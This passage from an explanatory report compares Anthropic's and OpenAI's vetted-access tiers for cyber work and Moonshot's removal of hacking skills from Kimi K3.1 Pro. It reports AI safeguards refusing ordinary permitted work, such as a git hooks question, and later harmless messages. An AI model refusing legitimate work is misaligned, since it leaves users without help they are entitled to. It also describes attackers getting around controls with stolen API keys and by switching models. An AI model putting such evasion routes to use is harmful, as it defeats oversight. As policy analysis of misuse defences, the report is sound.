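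Some of the rules address stolen accounts. Organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. Attackers in Anthropic's case reports had used keys stolen from customers, and an approved customer's key would be more useful to them. Most users in the programme must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

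Even after approval, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent, and warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for general defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. OpenAI's published rules allow individuals to apply only for Blue. Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. The reduced refusals are off by default, and customers can't build them into products for other people. If someone uses a customer's access credentials in breach of the rules, the contract terms also allow OpenAI to make the customer cover third-party claims, without the usual limits on liability.

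Established companies can probably meet these conditions more easily than independent researchers. Chris Anley argued that confirming a flaw may require an exploit. Anthropic's lowest tier covers validating vulnerabilities, but writing exploits falls under the second tier, which is closed to individuals. Some independent researchers will therefore be allowed to validate a flaw but not to write the exploit they need to confirm it.

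Safeguards can also stop users without approval during innocent work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer saves a version of a project. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that after one suspicious passage early in a conversation, later harmless messages could be refused, and researchers had to start again. Both reports date from April 2026, before the current tiers existed.

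The attackers in Talos's logs and Anthropic's reports included capable groups that relied on commercial models. Tim Becker, a critic whom PiunikaWeb also cites, therefore overstates the case when he argues that serious attackers host their own models, so the restrictions mostly burden defenders. But some of the attackers switched to other models when refused, and vetting users of one company's model can't prevent that.

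Neither company's rules include results, such as how many dishonest applicants it turned away or how many approved users later misused their access. Readers can therefore compare the two programmes' conditions but not how well they work. Neither programme would prevent an approved developer's agent from deleting the wrong files.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A company can't vet users or run classifiers on a model that other people operate on their own computers. Before publishing the weights, it can try to make the model less capable of harm.

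Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. When Moonshot announced the model in October 2026, it promised to publish the weights by November 4.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal therefore reduced the improvement between the two models by about a sixth, and K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model uses the same base as K3 but had much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs will probably also get better at exploiting them, even if it sees fewer examples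 of attacks.

TechInformed reports that UK and US evaluators found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. But K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser component, while the strongest models it was compared with succeeded in 20 on average. K3's limited skill, rather than its refusals, protected against misuse. That protection shrinks as models improve, so Moonshot had reason to worry about ability.

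Removing a skill is the only measure here that directly addresses both framing and task structure, because a missing skill, unlike a refusal, doesn't depend on how someone frames a request or what kind of task they set. Removal is also hard to correct after release, because a company can't recall weights that others have downloaded. The Decoder quotes a warning that open models' hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

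A model that is worse at writing exploits is worse at it for defenders as well as attackers. Some defenders may have chosen an open Chinese model to avoid refusals from other models, as Chris Thompson described. The hacking score measures how much skill the model lost, but not how much worse it became at finding or fixing flaws for system owners. Moonshot also can't restore the lost skill for a vetted group as easily as Anthropic or OpenAI can relax a classifier.
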